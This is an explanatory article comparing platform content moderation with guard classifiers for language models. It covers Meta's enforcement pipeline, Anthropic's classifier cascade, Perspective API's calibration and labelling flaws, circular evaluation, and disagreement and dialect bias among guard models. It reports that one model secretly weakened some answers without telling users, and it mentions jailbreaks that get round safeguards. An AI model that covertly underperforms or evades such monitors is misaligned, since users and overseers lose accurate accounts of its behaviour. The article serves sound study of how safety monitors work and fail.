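# What social-media content moderation teaches about guard classifiers for language models

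## Platform moderation and guard layers: the two systems compared

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's written rules and acting on posts that break them. Large platforms do most of this work with machine classifiers, programs that score how likely a text, image or video is to break a given rule. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use classifiers in a similar way. These classifiers run separately alongside the language model and check both users' requests and the model's answers. When either seems to break a rule, the classifiers trigger an action, such as blocking the answer. Each of these classifiers is called a guard classifier, and together they form the guard layer.

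Social-media platforms began moderating content years before language models had guard layers, and researchers, journalists and regulators have documented many of their failures. Some of these failures are likely to recur in guard layers because parts of the two systems are nearly the same. Others came from features of social media that chatbots lack.

### A post on Facebook

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has described its moderation system step by step. The system starts from a written policy, the Community Standards, which states what users may post. From this policy, the company makes labels, training data and instructions for its classifiers.

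Suppose someone posts an angry comment about a religious group. A model predicts how likely the comment is to be hate speech. A second system, which Meta (2022) calls its enforcement technology, uses that prediction to determine whether to delete the comment, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. Because prediction and action are separate, a platform can become stricter or more lenient without retraining its model, by moving the threshold, the score above which the system acts. In Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the threshold for automatic removal was an "extremely high likelihood of violation".

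Users post billions of items a day, far more than thousands of reviewers could read, so human review has to be the exception. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), in most categories software finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before any user reports it. That percentage excludes violations that neither software nor users found. Items sent to reviewers wait in a queue, which Meta orders by how much harm the content could do, how fast users are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules (Meta, 2024). Each decision then becomes training data for the classifier.

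Users can appeal when Meta removes their posts, and Meta restores posts it removed by mistake. For each rule, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the amount of content acted on, the number of appeals and the estimated prevalence, which is the share of content views that are of violating content.

Much of this is now changing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) said the company would move in phases to more advanced AI systems. People would still write the policies and make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. The new systems use large language models. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would cut back its outside reviewers at the same time. Language models already handle roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to The Decoder's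 *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well this works. Employees told the Guardian that the new systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since average accuracy across all posts can improve while accuracy on hard cases falls.

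### A request to Claude

The guard layer for Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic put on general release in June 2026, follows the same sequence. The written policy has two levels. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets out what customers may use its products for. The biology classifier also has its own "constitution", which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as a collection of rules for telling safeguarded content from allowed content. Anthropic develops training data from those rules and trains the classifier on it.

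Suppose a student asks Fable 5 a question about virology. Classifiers check the question, as they do every request, along with everything else the model reads, including web search results and uploaded files. A block can therefore come from text the student never typed, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns.

Running a second large model over all of this traffic takes a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, compares several designs. A single classifier that reads each exchange of request and answer increased computation by 150%. The production design begins with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version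 of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This arrangement increased computation by only 3.5%, and it refused 0.05% of production queries. Like Meta's system, it checks everything quickly and then examines the doubtful cases more closely, but it uses another model for the second check where Meta uses human reviewers.

If no classifier fires, the student gets Fable 5's answer and notices nothing. If one fires before or during the answer, the system usually falls back to a less capable model, which for biology is Claude Opus 5. The student sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If a user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message and try again. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. This process is much looser than a platform appeal because Anthropic doesn't promise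 a ruling on the individual request.

Guard layers can also take milder actions. In an example from Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system adds instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer away from harm.

Some checks run only afterwards, on whole accounts. Anthropic's software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose misuse that looks harmless one message at a time. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the account. For Fable 5 and models of similar capability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can trace attacks that stretch over many requests. OpenAI describes much the same arrangement for cybersecurity, with refusals trained into the model, then classifiers, then offline detection of misuse.

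### From Perspective to the guard classifier

Perspective API, an ancestor of these classifiers, was used in the comment sections of news sites. It is a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A program sends it a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion".

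Perspective API launched at a good time. Online harassment had surged, and that same year Germany passed the NetzDG, a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) traces how the service spread. It responded within a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and by 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day.

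Researchers adopted Perspective just as readily, and this is how it was first applied to language models. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how researchers had used Perspective. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter toxic text out of training data for language models, and in 61 they used it to score model outputs or flag user prompts. Perspective had therefore become part of AI safety research, though no one had designed it for that. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it was never fit for such a central role, because its labels and scores were flawed and Jigsaw retrained it without notice.

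Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and "now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which checks text that developers send to it, was closer to a guard classifier. It uses a model from OpenAI's GPT family and sorts text into eleven categories, including hate and harassment. Developers who wanted to protect a chatbot could reuse either service. In *Llama Guard*, a paper from Meta, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that existing tools were a poor fit because they did not distinguish a user's request from a chatbot's answer and each enforced one fixed policy. The tools also used small models, and developers could not retrain them because they were available only through an online service.

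Inan and colleagues built the classifier Llama Guard to address all four complaints. They took Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it further on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that in-house experts had labelled. Llama Guard's input contains the rules in plain language, followed by the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" the number of the broken rule. In one sample conversation in the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless but the answer counts as criminal planning, a difference that a single verdict on the exchange would hide.

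This design still yields a score, because a developer can read the probability that the model assigns to its first output word and set a threshold on it. Perspective's definition of toxicity was in its training labels, where users could not change it, but Llama Guard takes its rules as part of the input, so a developer can edit them and run the classifier again. The model may not apply a new rule well, however.

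Llama Guard is no longer current, but the approach of using one language model to check another became standard for frontier models, the most capable ones available. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier version of Anthropic's system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, about 19 extra refusals, and increased computation by 23.7%. Meta is now giving platform decisions to language models as well, so platform moderation and guard layers are using increasingly similar tools.

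### Counting mistakes

Every moderation or guard classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag harmless text, which is a false positive, or pass text that breaks a rule, which is a false negative. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests to a guard classifier, 100 of which break a rule, the false negatives are any of those 100 that it passes, and the false positives are any of the other 9,900 that it flags.

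| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of 10,000 requests, 100 break the rule, so the base rate, the share of rule-breaking requests before any filtering, is 1%. The classifier misses 10 of those 100, a false-negative rate of 10%, and flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 2%. Even with these low error rates, its precision, the share of flagged requests that break the rule, is 90 out of 288, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the requests the system blocks are therefore harmless.

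Raising the threshold would usually spare some of those 198 harmless requests and let more of the harmful ones through. Lowering it does the reverse. In practice, the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap, so no threshold removes both kinds of mistake.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's biology classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, which the company calls a safety margin. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of the year, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Comparing those figures with a guard classifier's precision would show little unless the base rates were similar.

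### Where the two systems differ

A social-media post usually has an audience, whose reports and resharing help platforms identify harmful content. In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team recalls that a misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's words and rely instead on how fast, and in what pattern, people were resharing it. A chatbot conversation has no resharing and no bystanders, and a user who has just obtained help with malware is unlikely to report it. AI companies can still look for suspicious behaviour across accounts, but, as the essay argues, they depend far more on the content itself.

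Harm also depends less on audience size when the conversation is private. A hateful post hurts more people as it spreads, so Meta puts viral posts near the front of its queue. A dangerous answer from a chatbot can do all its damage through the one person who asked for it. Counting views, as Meta does to calculate prevalence, would not capture that damage.

Social-media companies judge text that their users have already written, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes half of the conversation. The chatbot company can retrain that model, add instructions to its prompt or replace it, but a platform can't do any of this to its users. The chatbot company may also be held more responsible for the text. In the US, Section 230 generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, but legal experts largely agree that chatbot makers won't have this protection, according to Carozza and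 Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*.

Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared the two media feature by feature and found that generative AI content tends to be moderated before the user sees it, while platforms tend to act after a post is up. There are exceptions, since Meta removes many posts before anyone sees them and a guard classifier can cut off an answer while the user is reading it. The two systems differ more consistently in how long a decision can wait. A platform can hold a doubtful post for a reviewer and restore it days later, when it still has much of its value. A chatbot user expects a reply within seconds, so a person can hardly ever take part in the decision, and a reversal the next week comes too late for most requests.

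Appel also found moderation in generative AI less visible to users than moderation on platforms, because a model can give a blander answer without a reason. Fable 5's notices are an exception, but one of the model's safeguards was originally hidden. At the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 deliberately weakened its answers for some AI research work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or notify the user that it won't. Anthropic's support page now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that trigger a visible fallback. Demotion on platforms is similar to the original safeguard, because the person who posted may never notice it.

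### The dispute over the comparison

People from the platform world began urging AI companies to learn from it soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, Gahntz (2023), then a policy researcher at Mozilla, called platform moderation "still awful" but thought it held lessons for AI-generated content. One of Gahntz's examples was the image generator Midjourney, which had banned a list of words about the human reproductive system to stop sexualized pictures, so a user who typed "cervix" got no image.

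Carozza and Nossel sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on its most contentious moderation decisions. They warn that AI companies may repeat the platforms' mistakes "with graver consequences", and they call the companies' content policies "paper-thin". Meta's Community Standards run to roughly 80 pages, while the use policy for its chatbot takes up just over three. Carozza and Nossel also want users to be able to object to harmful or false content, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human.

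The page counts are weak evidence because a company with a short usage policy can have much more detailed rules for its classifiers, as Anthropic does with its biology constitution. The demand for a reply is harder to answer, because a feedback button is much less than a reply.

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) worries mainly about speed. Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, points out that platforms put up with years of terrorist content before they set up a shared database for identifying it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which leaves less time to learn this way. Vykhrest grants that AI systems bring new dangers because they generate content and take actions themselves. Appel also accepts that the analogy is imperfect, but argues that for regulation, most of the differences are of degree. That conclusion supports borrowing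 ideas such as outside audits and access for researchers, but whether a finding about Perspective's errors holds for a guard classifier still has to be measured.

The Forum AI essay makes the opposing case. Its author agrees that the two systems are alike, and says working on AI safety at Meta felt like "speed-running" fifteen years of moderation decisions, but disputes that those decisions were worth copying. The essay argues that platforms reduced every item to a single bit, whether to leave it up or take it down, which people then fought over. It calls rules "always the wrong frame". Because a chatbot's answer is still being written, the essay argues, the useful question is what it should say. The essay recommends using the input check to tell the model about the user's situation instead of as a gate, and putting most of the investment into training. It treats the output check as a last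 resort, and heavy reliance on it as a sign that something earlier has failed.

The essay overstates how binary platform moderation was. Platforms could demote a post without removing it, and the essay itself describes how they applied different standards to hosting a post and to recommending it. Guard layers also have options between allowing and blocking, in steering and fallbacks. Forum AI also evaluates chatbot answers against standards that experts help to write, which is close to what the essay recommends. Still, the argument is a good one for questions about politics or mental health, because answers to them can be better or worse in many ways and a classifier that can only block cannot produce a better one.

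It is much less convincing for a request that might help someone build a biological weapon. The developer wants the model to give no useful help however the user phrases the request, and some of the people asking will work hard to get around the model's training. So the disagreement is largely about how far developers can trust training on its own. Anthropic has not been willing to rely on training alone for the most dangerous subjects. It launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that most of the people affected would have legitimate questions.

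## How a written rule becomes a classifier score

A written rule becomes a classifier score in several steps. The company writes instructions for annotators, who label example texts. Their labels become training data for a model, and the score is the model's prediction of the label. The rule's meaning can change at any of these steps. Perspective is a good case to study because Jigsaw published an unusual amount about it, including tests of its errors. Hartmann and colleagues caution that this openness is also why its faults are so well known, and that closed competitors were not necessarily better.

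### From definition to label

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions given to annotators, which Rieder and Skop (2021) quote in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, required only one of these conditions, and "somewhat likely" was enough to meet the second. They covered any comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave.

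This matters because rudeness often doesn't drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which toxic conversations on Twitter drew more and deeper replies than others, and an experiment in which people spent less time on social media once researchers had removed toxic posts from their feeds. A comment that calls someone's tax plan idiotic and draws forty angry replies arguably isn't toxic by the public definition, since people stayed to argue. But an annotator following the instructions would label it toxic, and Perspective learned from the annotators' labels.

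The annotators were crowd workers who were given eight examples and rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten of them rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label, which hid who had disagreed. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A merged label therefore depends on who was in the annotator pool, which Jigsaw did not document.

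A one-sentence definition leaves a lot to the reader's judgment. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) asked five people who already had weeks of practice labelling abuse to label the same 1,000 tweets using Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. One labelled 12 tweets as toxic and another labelled 103.

Perspective also offered scores built from the New York Times's archive of 16 million moderated comments. Nobody wrote a definition for annotators, because the labels were tags that Times moderators had attached to comments over the years, with no thought of training a classifier. Moderators had rejected most of the comments under a single tag, "inflammatory". A former community editor told Rieder and Skop that the Times would probably have used finer tags had it known they would be used this way. Other news sites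 later used one of the scores to promote good discussion, and so adopted the Times's moderation habits.

### Text without its conversation

Perspective scored a short text without any information about who was writing, to whom, or what either had said before, and the annotators had labelled comments without that information too. "You people never learn" could be a football fan teasing friends or an insult to an ethnic group, and Perspective had to give both the same score. Hartmann and colleagues report that its failures were worst where meaning depended on context. It scored replies as hateful when they argued against hate, and it missed hatred that a reader recognises only from background knowledge. It also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit Jigsaw's documentation did not mention, so abuse after that point did not affect the score.

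Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, said the toxicity model scores a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Similarity is a reasonable guide to plain insults but a poor one to anything that needs interpretation. Researchers still used the toxicity score to measure related concepts. Gervais and colleagues, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared it with human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets. Perspective's F1, which combines precision with the share of violations found and is 1 for a perfect classifier, did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

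### What a score of 0.7 means

The score was supposed to predict readers' judgements. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explained that if seven in ten raters call a comment toxic, a model might give it 70%. A higher score would then mean that more readers would object to the comment, not that it was more severe.

Even that reading requires the classifier to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic. Perspective's scores could not be calibrated on ordinary text, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic.

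Suppose a score of 0.7 is exactly right on that half-toxic dataset, so that comments with this score are toxic in seven cases out of ten. The odds are 7 to 3. Now move to a forum where one comment in ten is toxic. There are nine harmless comments for every toxic one, so the harmless side of the odds grows ninefold, to 7 to 27, and the chance that a comment scoring 0.7 is toxic falls to about 21%. If one comment in a hundred is toxic, the odds are 7 to 297 and the chance is about 2%. In general:

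odds on real text = odds on the balanced dataset × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

The formula assumes that toxic and harmless comments each look the same in both places and only their proportions differ. Real forums also differ in vocabulary and topic, which can raise or lower the figure.

Vidgen and colleagues measured the gap between Perspective's toxicity scores and human judgements. They collected 8.93 million tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election and had five annotators label 1,000 of them, spread evenly over Perspective's range of scores. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only a 20% chance of being judged toxic by a majority of the annotators. Each annotator's own rate of toxic labels was also well below Perspective's scores, so the use of a majority vote doesn't explain the gap.

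Perspective still ranked the tweets well. Given one toxic tweet and one harmless tweet from the sample, it scored the toxic one higher about 90% of the time. A moderator could therefore use the scores to decide what to read first, but a researcher who added them up to estimate the amount of abuse would get far too high a figure. After Vidgen and colleagues adjusted the scores to match human labels, the average squared gap between score and label fell from 0.25 to 0.06 on tweets not used for the adjustment. About a thousand labelled tweets were enough to make the adjustment, though a new kind of text would need new labels.

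Guard classifiers have the same problem. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks and found their scores overconfident. Calibration was also poor under jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares a guard classifier from the company Reflection with general language models asked for a verdict. Newer models that reason before answering tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, probably because they have settled on an answer by the time they state it. Such scores leave little room for moving a threshold.

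In that comparison, the general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched Iris on harmful requests at its default setting, with an F1 of 88.5% against 88.8%. When each model could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. The benchmark is Reflection's own, so the size of Iris's lead is uncertain, but this can't easily explain why DeepSeek did so much worse under the 5% limit. Ovalle and colleagues advise developers to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations. Vidgen and colleagues gave similar advice for Perspective, and it applies equally to guard classifiers.

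### Circular evaluation

Developers could have caught more of Perspective's errors by checking its output against an independent measure, but they often checked it against Perspective itself. Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop in influential research on toxic language. Researchers used Perspective to label datasets, counting texts as toxic if they scored above a threshold such as 0.7. They trained classifiers and text generators on those labels, then graded the results with Perspective, either directly or through benchmarks labelled with it, such as RealToxicityPrompts. Developers including Google and DeepMind also used Perspective to remove text from their language models' training data.

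Suppose Perspective wrongly scores a harmless slang phrase as toxic. The filter removes the phrase from the training data, so the language model seldom writes it. A detector trained on Perspective's labels learns to flag it. When Perspective is also used to evaluate both, the language model appears non-toxic and the detector appears accurate, because the evaluation contains the same error as the filter and the labels. A better detector that allowed the phrase would score lower.

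Hartmann and colleagues infer this loop from how published papers used the tool, and they did not measure how much error it added. Their reasoning holds without that measurement, but having it would help in judging how much of the research the loop spoiled. They propose that no tool should both label training data and grade the models built from it, a rule that guard classifiers already make hard to follow.

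### When language models write the labels

In-house experts labelled the data for the first Llama Guard. Developers of newer guard classifiers often give language models the written policy and have them label the data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a dataset of more than 1.19 million examples. Several Qwen models labelled the texts that had no labels, and the team combined their votes, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The combined votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels.

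One of the team's experiments shows that changing the training data can change how a classifier applies a rule, even if nobody edits the rule. When they doubled the proportion of safe examples, the classifier became more permissive and labelled some borderline texts safe instead of unsafe. The team then used this effect to create a "controversial" label. They trained stricter and looser models on different mixes of data and applied the label to texts on which the models disagreed. The policy defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement, but in the training data it is largely content on which differently trained models disagreed. The two categories may overlap a good deal, but they are not the same, just as toxicity and its labels were not.

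Voting also tends to remove the cases where a rule is least clear. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard classifier for finance, medicine and law, where general classifiers miss harm expressed in technical terms. Three language models from different companies assigned each text to a category, and Choi and colleagues kept the text only if at least two models chose the same one. This excluded 4.8% of the specialist texts, including any that all three models had labelled unsafe but placed in three different categories.

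The remaining labels can still be wrong despite agreement. One prompt in the ExpGuard data asks how to carry out arbitrage betting, which means backing every outcome with different bookmakers at odds that guarantee a profit. The label is "harmful", although the accompanying explanation includes the caveat that arbitrage isn't always illegal and relies partly on betting sites' terms of service. A company's policy might well allow that question, but a classifier trained on the label would learn to block it, and nobody could tell that from reading the policy.

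Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that something is lost when a policy becomes a prompt. On a platform, specialists draft guidelines, moderators test them, and people argue over the difficult cases. Those arguments settle much of what a rule means. A prompt has to convey all of that in one text written for a machine. Neumann and colleagues offer no measurements. A good prompt can include the difficult cases and how people settled them, but people have to argue over those cases first.

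The circularity is also returning in new forms. Choi and colleagues used labels from OpenAI's moderation service to choose which real chatbot conversations went into their training data, so anything the service fails to detect could affect the selection. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard as a feedback signal for training chat models to be safer. This is a sensible use, but if the same classifier also measures the resulting model's safety, it will miss the same problems it missed during that model's training.

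Ovalle and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, check public benchmarks against Reflection's policy. They then removed the roughly 16% of items whose original labels both models flagged as conflicting with the policy. Both models were also in the comparison that followed, so the filter removed items that both would probably have got wrong. The filtering doesn't seem to have been intended to favour any competitor, least of all Iris, but it makes the scores on the filtered benchmarks hard to interpret.

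### How far guard classifiers agree

If policies and labels leave so much open to interpretation, guard classifiers from different developers should often disagree. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested this by running three open guard classifiers of similar size on 308,308 English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The classifiers were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which its developers released with the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench.

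They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most text is harmless, so classifiers that rarely flag anything will agree on most texts anyway. If two classifiers each flag 10% of texts at random, they will agree on 82% of them (81% that neither flags and 1% that both do). If two real classifiers with the same flag rate agree on 90%, they are 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of 0.44.

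MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. A developer who replaced Llama Guard 3 with Qwen3Guard and kept the default settings would enforce a quite different rule, although both classifiers output "unsafe".

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between policies. On sentences that none of four older toxicity and keyword filters had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard 3's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the way the text represented people. Stranisci and colleagues also counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, which makes it look stricter than a developer might set it. The kappas therefore don't measure how consistently guard classifiers would apply one shared rule, but they do show that a flag means little without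 knowing which guard model raised it and under which policy.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two annotators read 500 of the sentences and say whether they would remove each one. The annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that guard classifiers had flagged. For example, all three classifiers flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, which the annotators would have kept as a political viewpoint.

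The 91% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many of a guard layer's blocks are wrong. The annotators were two linguistics undergraduates on an internship. They agreed on 85% of sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46, because they would have kept most sentences and so would often have agreed by chance. The 500 sentences also deliberately included extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed, which are likely to include many doubtful flags.

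The annotators also had a different task from the classifiers. They decided whether to remove a document from a collection of web text, whereas a guard classifier judges whether a chatbot should respond to a user. Someone could reasonably keep an escort agency's advertisement in an archive and still not want a chatbot to write one. The audit also gave the classifiers stray web sentences as though users had typed them. It is therefore weaker evidence that these classifiers fail at their intended job than that they react to sensitive subjects in ordinary prose, and to some identity groups more than others.

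The closest human comparison for that job comes from Ovalle and colleagues. Their panel of language models, labelling chatbot text under Reflection's policy, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of 2,574 requests and 83% of 4,274 responses. These figures are much more encouraging, but they are raw percentages, which include agreement by chance. For requests, 88% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.76 if the panel and the humans each called half of them harmful, but only 0.33 if each called a tenth of them harmful.

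### Whether a fuller view solves the problem

A developer could argue that Perspective's troubles came from judging isolated snippets by a one-sentence definition, whereas guard classifiers can read the whole conversation and many also take a detailed policy. Hartmann and colleagues partly agree. They credit open guard models with handling context better because the policy goes into the prompt, but add that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition.

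A fuller policy helps somewhat. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to use the rules in its input by sometimes deleting the category that a text violated and changing the correct answer to "safe". They tested it on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original rules, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples for each category. Most of the gain came with the descriptions and examples, which suggests that developers should write down their difficult cases as well as their principles.

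Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained guard models to apply user-supplied policies of one to a hundred rules. These models judge the actions of AI agents, which one policy may allow and another forbid. The four-billion-parameter version was right 89% of the time on the team's own test and 72% on DynaBench, a separate benchmark. In the Iris comparison, every model that could accept a policy was given Reflection's policy. The dedicated guard models still trailed Iris by more than ten points of F1, even though Iris learned the policy only in training and doesn't read it when it runs. Reflection's home advantage explains some of the gap, but models given the same policy text clearly still apply it differently.

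The best evidence on the value of seeing the conversation is indirect. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*'s results for the smallest model, the choice of mode changed F1 by 11 to 14 points on three of the seven English benchmarks of user requests. Strict mode did better on one and loose mode on the other two, as one would expect if the benchmarks' labellers had different thresholds for calling a request unsafe. On the seven benchmarks of chatbot responses, the choice never changed F1 by more than 2.4 points. So whether a text is unsafe seems less open to dispute when the chatbot's response is available to read.

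Iris fits this pattern, since at the 5% limit it caught 93.2% of harmful responses but only 78.6% of harmful requests. Reflection's panel doesn't, because it agreed with humans less often on responses than on requests. A direct test would run one classifier on the same messages with and without the earlier turns, but none of these comparisons does that.

Some context is also missing from every transcript, because nearly everything the classifier receives about the user comes from the user, who may be lying. A nurse and a poisoner can both say they are nurses and ask which dose is fatal. The context problem therefore shrinks much more when the classifier checks an answer, which either contains the dangerous details or doesn't, than when it has to judge the user's intent from a request.

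## Errors by dialect and identity in English

A classifier that judges text without knowing who wrote it can make more mistakes about some groups than others. The difference in false-positive or false-negative rates is called the error gap. In the best-known case, toxicity classifiers of the late 2010s flagged African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, much more readily than mainstream English. Guard classifiers also flag text about some groups more often than text about others, though this may be partly due to the kind of web page the test sentences came from.

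### How a classifier comes to penalise a group

The simplest cause of these errors is a word that appears mostly in abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw's researchers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The paper traces the problem to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, 100,000 comments would include 500 with the word "gay", and 288 of those (58%) would be toxic. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity would be right more often than not on such data, and it would see too few harmless examples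 to learn to tell harmless uses from abusive ones.

A classifier can also learn to associate a dialect with abuse, even without any identity words. Abuse is rare, so researchers usually find examples by searching for suspicious terms instead of labelling random posts. One widely used dataset of tweets, published in 2017, began with terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) explained that speakers of African American English often used some of those terms, so the search returned a disproportionate number of their tweets. (Davidson had helped build the 2017 dataset.) Annotators labelled 77% of the tweets in the dataset offensive and another 6% hateful.

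Annotators make this worse when they misread in-group speech. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three groups of annotators. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the likely race of its author. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the first group's answers were that the tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the group that saw the dialect and 30.1% in the group told to consider race. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it can't establish which labels were right.

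Sap and others later found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026).

### What the early studies measured

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the 2017 dataset and tested it on tweets left out of its training data. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it classed 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, which uses vocabulary typical of mostly white areas.

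The classifier was still more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%), because so few of the dialect's tweets had a harmless label. It got 5.7% of all the dialect's tweets wrong, so if it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive ones, those made up at most about 12% of the set. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for speakers of the dialect. The classifier missed more offensive content in the white-aligned tweets, where it passed 7.9% of those that annotators had labelled hateful or offensive as harmless, compared with 1.1% for African American English.

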